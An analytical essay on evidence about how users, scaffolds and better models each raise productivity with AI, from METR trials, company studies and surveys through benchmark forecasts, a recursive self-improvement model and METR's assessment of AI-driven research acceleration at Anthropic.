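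Researchers who follow the same people over time see output grow by $\lambda + \mu$ a month. If they compare different people in the same week, those with an extra month of experience do better by $\lambda + \kappa$. Suppose the results are 5 percent and 3 percent. Learning ($\lambda$) could be worth 3 percent a month, with better models ($\mu$) adding 2 percent and early starters no different from anyone else ($\kappa = 0$). Learning could also be worth nothing, with better models adding 5 percent a month and people who started a month earlier being 3 percent better regardless of experience ($\kappa$). Researchers can't tell these cases apart even if they combine both kinds of study.

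Researchers could measure the effect of practice by giving a fixed model to randomly chosen people, letting them practise for months, and then comparing them with other randomly chosen people who were new to it. The large studies from 2026 are observational, and the people in them mostly decided for themselves when to start using AI and how much to use it.

### Experienced and new users of the same models

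In its March Economic Index report, which covers one week in February, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points when it also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country.

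The comparison covers a single week and adjusts for the choice of model, so better models can't explain the gap. The gap could still reflect differences between the people. Anthropic acknowledges that early users may be more technical, and that the data leave out people who tried Claude and gave up. Also, Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

A gap of this size could appear without any learning if less successful users gave up. In a hypothetical group of 100 new users, half succeed 60 percent of the time and half 40 percent, so the average is 50 percent. Nobody improves, but half of the less successful users leave within six months. The remaining 75 users succeed 53.3 percent of the time on average, 3.3 points more than a new group of 100 with the original mix.

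Experienced users were more likely to go back and forth with Claude and improve the result in stages, which is some evidence of real learning. Anthropic had expected them to hand over whole tasks more often.

Knowledge of the subject also matters, and people don't necessarily gain it by using AI. In the newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, who teaches at Wharton, describes a study of people who used Claude Code. Software engineers succeeded at coding tasks about as often as people in other professions, but people with more experience in the field they were working on succeeded more often. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a similar pattern among about 160,000 programmers. The less experienced programmers used AI most, but the experienced ones got the productivity gains.

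OpenAI's data show how differently people use the same technology. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared three groups who could all use both Codex and ChatGPT:

| Users, June 2026 | Share who had used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of the text generated |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

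Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what a model can do, use would look similar wherever the same model was available. They infer that access to files, skills, management and ways of checking work also matter. That seems right, but OpenAI is a very unusual workplace, where staff have no usage limits and know the models well. The Next Web notes that the study doesn't address whether the company encourages its employees to use Codex. Everyone who wrote the study worked for OpenAI as an employee or paid contractor.

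The gap between companies also seems to be widening. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the top 10% of business customers by AI use generated 8.3 times as much text per user in June 2026 as customers in the middle of the range, up from 2.6 times in January. Both groups had the same models. But OpenAI re-ranked its customers by text per user each month, so the figures don't track particular companies as they learn. The amount of text is also a poor measure of the work done, as Vats and Golev's comparison of scaffolds showed.

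### Trials with experienced programmers

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had sixteen programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

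That result applies to the tools of February to June 2025, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR began a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR estimated that the returning programmers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, with a margin of uncertainty from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The estimate for the new programmers was 4 percent less, with a margin that also included no effect.

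METR considers even these estimates unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so the keenest users stayed out of the trial. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. These problems probably made the benefit of AI look smaller than it was.

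The results for the returning programmers don't isolate the effect of learning. METR observed the same people twice, but the second time they had newer tools as well as more experience, and there were only ten of them. The change from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster, if real, combines both effects.

Surveys are easier to repeat but less trustworthy. In May 2026 METR published one in which respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The first estimate is for the same period in which AI slowed experienced programmers down in METR's trial. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the survey respondents were different people and estimated value instead of time. Still, METR's staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

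### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before the changes are added. Staff could use AI coding tools without limits.

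Pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To find out how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after first using the tools. Their basic calculation splits the change into three factors, which multiply:

| Source of the change | Factor, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Starting to use AI | 1.15 |
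| Accumulated use of AI | 1.57 |
| Other changes after the announcement | 0.95 |
| Total | 1.72 |

He and colleagues' main estimate of the total is 1.46, after adjusting for everything that affected the whole company in a given month. In this estimate, the gain from starting to use AI was about 12 percent, and accumulated use again accounted for most of the rest.

It is tempting to interpret accumulated use as learning. He and colleagues measure it by the number of lines of code, $L$, that AI has already written for a programmer, and in the basic calculation output rises in proportion to

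$$(1+L)^{0.041}$$

Each doubling of $L$ is therefore associated with about 3 percent more pull requests ($2^{0.041} \approx 1.03$). This relationship has the same mathematical form as a factory's learning curve, but it is far flatter than a curve where costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling.

But accumulated use can raise output, or appear to, for reasons other than learning. Programmers who are already productive produce more AI-written code. The company also spent much more on computation, with its monthly bill for Claude Code rising from $42 to $856 per programmer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per programmer rose only about 1.7-fold. Someone who runs five agents instead of one may get more done without having learned much.

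Better models are the other obvious explanation. Anthropic released three important models during the study: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of each release and, as a check, the effect of an imaginary release in August 2025. The imaginary release appeared to help as much as the real ones, so the method couldn't separate the effect of new models from the general rise in AI use. Adjusting for each month doesn't fully solve this, because a better model mainly helps the people who use it, who also accumulate the most use.

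The size of the effect is uncertain too. Two other statistical methods, which compare programmers only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI, give average gains from adoption of 14 and 18 percent. Neither figure is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

There is better evidence that the extra pull requests contained real work. Their median size rose from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that programmers weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces to meet a target. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44 percent in newer parts of the company's software and 12 percent in parts that dated from before 2022, where it could have been due to chance. This may help explain why METR's programmers, who worked on mature projects, did so poorly with AI in 2025.

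The company's experience is therefore good evidence that the same staff can produce far more code within a year of adopting AI. We don't know how much they would have gained with the models of mid-2025.

### Between code and finished product

An increase in pull requests does not necessarily mean an increase in finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 programmers to follow the gains from AI through later stages of software development. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of *commits*, the sets of changes that programmers save as they work, by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent.

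As MIT Sloan summarises the results, most of this gain disappeared before the software reached users:

| Stage | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Coding activity | up to 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |
| App downloads | no corresponding increase |

Programmers who used AI made 2.8 times as many commits but only 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as many commits. Part of this gap may come from agents saving their work in smaller steps than people do, but Demirer and colleagues attribute it mainly to the work people still have to do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, extra work by AI would be useless without more human work to match it. In Jones's model of research, an elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to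 a $\theta$ of −3, a stronger bottleneck than the −1 he usually assumes.

He and colleagues observed one of these human steps directly. At their company the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. Reviewers coped largely by looking less closely. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers took over much of the work and by the end covered 84 percent of pull requests. Even so, pull requests written by AI took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to approval.

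Less human review didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. Programmers didn't undo a larger share of changes or have to fix AI-written changes unusually often in the following two weeks. But these checks would miss problems that take longer to appear, such as code that nobody understands well enough to change a year later.

Companies can partly remove the review bottleneck, as this one did, with AI reviewers and new rules about which changes need a person's approval. The lack of extra downloads is harder to fix. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total use. Faster programming doesn't give people more time to use apps, so many of the new ones may have competed for the same users. An app can still be better or cheaper to make, but download counts wouldn't show either benefit.

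### Effects on companies' earnings

Few companies report that AI has clearly made them more profitable. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said their company was scaling up its use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 percent. Yet only 37 percent of all respondents attributed any of their company's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before.

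Eighty percent said AI had made them personally more productive. METR's trial shows that people can be badly wrong about this, so some of the gap between 80 and 37 percent may come from gains that don't exist. Real gains could also fail to reach profits. An employee who finishes a report an hour early saves the company money only if they use the hour for something useful. Competition may also force companies to pass savings on to customers, which leaves profits unchanged. The survey came only a year after the previous one, and companies still paying to reorganise may be at the low point of the J-curve that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe.

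A yes-or-no question about profits can't show whether the benefits are growing at companies that already had some. Growth would be more likely to show up in the share of respondents who credited AI with at least 5 percent of profits and called its value significant, but that share also stayed at about 6 percent.

Nearly three-quarters of that small group said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. This fits the history of electric motors, which brought the largest gains to factories that rearranged their machines. But the group has only 92 people, who reported both the redesign and the profits themselves. Companies already making money from AI would also have had more reason to redesign their work.

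### If the models stopped improving

Some people credit Mollick with predicting that today's models alone would transform much of white-collar work over the next five to ten years. In his newsletter, he puts more emphasis on how fast models are improving. But he also argues that a good scaffold can add to what a model does, and that institutions fall further behind because they change at human speed. If he is right about institutions, existing models have a lot of unused potential.

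The differences between users support this. Companies with the same models vary widely in how much they use them and what they do with them, and most of McKinsey's respondents have not redesigned their work. Even the modest gain in software releases would matter if it spread widely. A 30 percent increase in finished work would add about 5.4 percent a year if it spread over five years, or about 2.7 percent a year over ten. US productivity has grown by about 1.8 percent a year since 1870, so either would more than double that rate while the gain was spreading.

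Software is an especially favourable case, however. OpenAI notes in *Enterprise signals* that programmers can give an agent a clear context and test its work, whereas much office work is hard to specify and has no agreed standard of success. Johnston and colleagues cite a field experiment by Dillon and colleagues (2025), in which office workers with a built-in AI tool saved time, especially on email, but showed little sign of changing the amount or mix of their work. The tool was an older one that mainly helped with email, meetings and writing. Agents can do much more, but better agents usually come with better models.

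A halt in new models could also make learning to use existing ones more worthwhile, because procedures that teams build around a model's weaknesses would keep their value, and other companies could copy them. But people would still have to do or check any task the model can't do reliably, however experienced they became.

The prediction seems plausible for programming and other work where checking a result takes much less time than producing it. It goes well beyond the evidence for the rest of white-collar work, because most of the measured gains come from software and from a period when the models kept improving. A company could help settle the question by keeping one downloadable model unchanged for several years and recording how much finished work its staff produce with it.

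## What these arguments change in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters lack records of how much people can do with an unchanged model, so they mostly extend past trends. Those trends already reflect models, scaffolds and users' skills improving together, so a forecast that adds a separate allowance for better use of models can count the same progress twice.

METR's time horizon is a good example. METR gives an AI system tasks that skilled people have also done, and fits a curve to the system's chance of success:

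$$P = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and $\alpha$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the value of $t$ at which $P$ is 50 percent. A better scaffold raises $h$, just as a better model does.

In January 2026 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 89 days since 2024. That is 3.6-fold and 17-fold growth a year, and both rates already include any gains from better scaffolds. A forecaster should add extra growth for scaffolds only if scaffolds will improve faster than they did in those years, or if the forecast is about people with better scaffolds than METR's. The latest horizons are hard to interpret because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

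### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) separated the two sources of progress by making two forecasts, one for agents in a simple scaffold with three tools and one for the best agents on public leaderboards. They extended the trend in the ratings that leading models get when people compare their answers, then used an S-shaped curve to convert ratings into scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

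| SWE-bench Verified | Simple scaffold | Best public scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 33% | 62.2% |
| Forecast for January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Expected date of a 90% score | January 2028 | March 2026 |

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores show how double counting works. The best scaffold multiplied the model's odds of success by about 3.3. Applying that factor to the 54 percent forecast for simple agents gives about 80 percent, a reasonable estimate for agents with good scaffolds. Applying it to the 87 percent forecast gives about 96 percent, which counts scaffolds twice because the data behind that forecast already included the best ones.

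By January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 running in the minimal mini-SWE-agent solved about 74 percent of the problems, and the best published scores were slightly above 80 percent. Simple agents had done far better than forecast, and the best agents somewhat worse, so the gap between them was about 7 points instead of the predicted 33. Simple agents reached 74 percent roughly eleven months earlier than the forecast's curve predicted.

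Developers had meanwhile trained models to reason step by step and use tools, so a simple scaffold left less of their ability unused. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored this development and might be too conservative. The value of a good scaffold can therefore shrink quickly, even if the combined trend stays close to what forecasters expected.

SWE-bench Verified turned out to be a poor test of the higher forecast. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, the highest fair score would have been about 84 percent, below the forecast's 87 percent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores without a gain in ability. It concluded that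 the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

### Reasoning models and the faster trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a break in the trend of four capability measures. For each, it fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models' results and checked how well they predicted later ones. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

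The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no external tools, a setting developers have not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

Whether this acceleration came from better models or better application depends on which part of the system is held fixed. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models combined several changes, including more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning. Only the extra inference compute counts as application if the weights are fixed, but all three changes count if only the base model is. Because the changes arrived within a few months of one another, we can't tell from the trend how much each contributed.

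Part of the acceleration may come from the tests. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 emphasise mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. METR's tasks range from single actions to projects of many hours, and small improvements have a larger effect on long tasks. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 95 to 98 percent, its chance of completing a 20-step task rises from 36 to 67 percent. Steady improvement can therefore look like acceleration when models begin to attempt longer tasks.

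Forecasts also depend on the scale used to measure capability. METR measured a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that one release would have added more than all previous AI research combined. A rising time horizon is good evidence of progress, but a model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable.

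### When would AI research become self-sustaining?

When researchers use an AI model to build its successor, better application today can produce a more capable model tomorrow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would make progress accelerate by itself, without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration". In their model, one turn of the loop works as follows:

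1. If algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, a model trained with the same computation gains about 0.065 ECI points.
2. The more capable model makes research more productive. The unknown quantity $e$ is the proportional gain per ECI point.
3. Research effort that is 1 percent higher eventually makes algorithms about 1 percent more efficient. This estimate comes from recent years, when both roughly tripled each year.

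The strength of the loop is the product of the three effects:

$$L = 6.5 \times e \times 1$$

Acceleration sustains itself if $L$ is above 1, which requires $e$ to be above about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so meeting that threshold would have required the switch to Opus 4.8 to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a rough estimate for the period since early 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which offered engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had made them four times as productive. If we take that at face value, each point added about 9 percent:

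$$e = \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087, \qquad L \approx 0.56$$

The true value was probably lower, since people tend to overestimate such gains and human work is only one part of research.

A loop with $L$ below 1 can still make progress much faster. If $L$ is 0.56, each 1 percent of progress leads to another 0.56 percent, then another 0.31 percent, and so on, for a total that approaches $1/(1-0.56)$, or about 2.3 percent. In the long run, capability would grow about 2.3 times as fast as without the loop, but only while staff and computing power kept growing. A doubling in the rate of progress therefore wouldn't prove that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

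The estimate is easy to dispute in either direction. The gain per point probably rises as models improve, because going from one weak model to the next hardly helps researchers, while later improvements help a lot. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, each unit of it may achieve less than they think. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

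Even a strong loop could stop producing gains if AI can improve only some parts of training, because the other parts then limit the total gain, as in Amdahl's law. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies another limit, the time each turn of the loop takes. Growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the length of a turn rapidly approaches zero. If each new model took at least a month to train, for instance, there could be at most twelve turns a year.

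### Anthropic's faster progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) provides more direct evidence. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

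Progress on Anthropic's version of the ECI was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI. On those figures, AI's contribution alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

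These numbers are very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The tests mostly have answers that are easy to check. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also considered it possible that progress before October 2025 had been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

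Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration is overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In August 2026 the company said it had not reached this threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. By early November it was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra (2026) thinks METR's results show that Anthropic has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). But METR's estimate is 1.9, with a margin that extends down to 1.5, so it can't settle whether Anthropic has reached the twofold threshold.

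Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues that doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger speedup for individual researchers. If training computation and better algorithms each normally contribute half of the progress, and computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If computing power for experiments matters as much as researchers' work, researchers have to work about nine times as fast to triple the pace of algorithmic improvement, because $9^{1/2} = 3$. Cotra allows for a smaller effect on algorithms but raises the estimate because ideas become harder to find, and arrives at roughly tenfold.

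Anthropic's employees reported a similar figure in October, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This is close to the gain that Cunningham's model would have required for self-sustaining acceleration. Over the 16 ECI points in the earlier calculation, the threshold $e$ of just over 0.15 gives a gain of $\exp(16/6.5)$, or about 12-fold. But the best internal model is presumably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average gain per point would still be somewhat below the threshold.

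The match between Cotra's estimate and the employees' only weakly supports either. METR called the employees' answers very weak evidence because they came from quick, informal polls. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small.

The amount of code written is no better a measure of research progress. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa argues that this implies a much smaller gain in research. If researchers spent half their time coding and every project needed the same mix of coding and other work, infinitely fast coding could at most double the amount of each they did. The eightfold increase suggests that Anthropic's engineers now use code more freely, for instance to test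 ideas they would previously have dropped.

Human researchers still direct the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The evidence therefore supports the claim that progress has accelerated at one company, probably mostly because of AI, but it does not show that progress would keep accelerating if the supply of people and chips stopped growing.

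### If models stop improving

A complete halt in model development is unlikely, but in September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. If models stopped improving, better scaffolds and other techniques could probably still add as much as six months to a year of recent progress on well-studied tasks. The gain could be larger on messy work that few people have tried to improve. Once those gains were used up, AI systems would probably improve much more slowly.

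The economic effect would last much longer, because most firms have barely begun to use existing AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite Yotzov and colleagues' survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Some of that unused potential may never become profitable, but the history of electric motors suggests that it can take decades to find out.

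Research could speed up for a while as laboratories ran more copies of the models and gave them more tasks. But new algorithms would no longer produce a more capable AI researcher, which would break the loop in Cunningham's model. Research would then settle at a faster pace than before, at least until other bottlenecks tightened.

### If models improve but application lags

In this case benchmark scores would keep rising while most of the economy changed slowly. The executives in the same survey expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, less than half a percent a year. Such forecasts can easily be wrong, but nothing in them suggests that executives are planning for a sudden transformation.

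AI companies would be an exception. They can use a new model before anyone else, their staff know it well, and a computer can check the results of much of their work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter for the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones did not, for example if a model became excellent at optimising code but still couldn't manage an unfamiliar project. AI research could then be very fast, while medicine and construction advanced at close to their usual pace.

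### If both improve together

Better models and better application make each other more valuable, and they can also pay for further growth, because firms that find AI useful spend more on it and AI companies can then buy more chips. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Revenue doesn't measure how much customers produce, but they would be unlikely to increase their spending this fast for long without some benefit.

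Capability would probably continue to improve faster than it did before 2025. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months, but according to Infobae, METR had little confidence in this conclusion. In August 2025, superforecasters gave an 8 percent chance, and experts a 20 percent chance, that effective computation (training computation combined with better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Those odds look low given METR's estimate of roughly twofold acceleration at one company, but the estimate covers only a year and mostly tasks that are easy to check.

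Physical and political limits would still matter. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Slower growth in the supply of chips and power would hold back both research and the economy.

AI companies currently seem to fit this forecast best, while most other firms are closer to the one in which application lags. A single date for "transformative AI" leaves out that difference.

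### Why some people expect years and others decades

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence around the end of 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers a twofold acceleration in 2026 to be several months ahead of that timeline. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

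The two forecasts are partly about different things, so both could be right for a while. *AI 2027* depends on applying AI to AI research, which happens inside a few companies whose staff are keen to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with hospitals, courts, factories and offices. METR's findings support *AI 2027*'s assumption that AI companies can apply their own models quickly, while the survey of executives supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that other organisations will adopt AI more slowly.

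Much as in Vinding's single-bottleneck model, the AI Futures Project assumes that faster research will soon produce systems capable enough to overcome most obstacles to their use. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, assume that most of these obstacles lie outside the AI system, so making it more capable removes few of them. A twofold acceleration in progress on coding and mathematics tests is consistent with both assumptions.

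Evidence from work whose results are harder to check would better distinguish these views. The case for a timeline of decades would weaken considerably if new models soon began to run long business projects reliably and firms that adopted them grew much faster than their competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how AI is applied would look much stronger if research at AI companies kept accelerating for several years while other firms' output barely changed.
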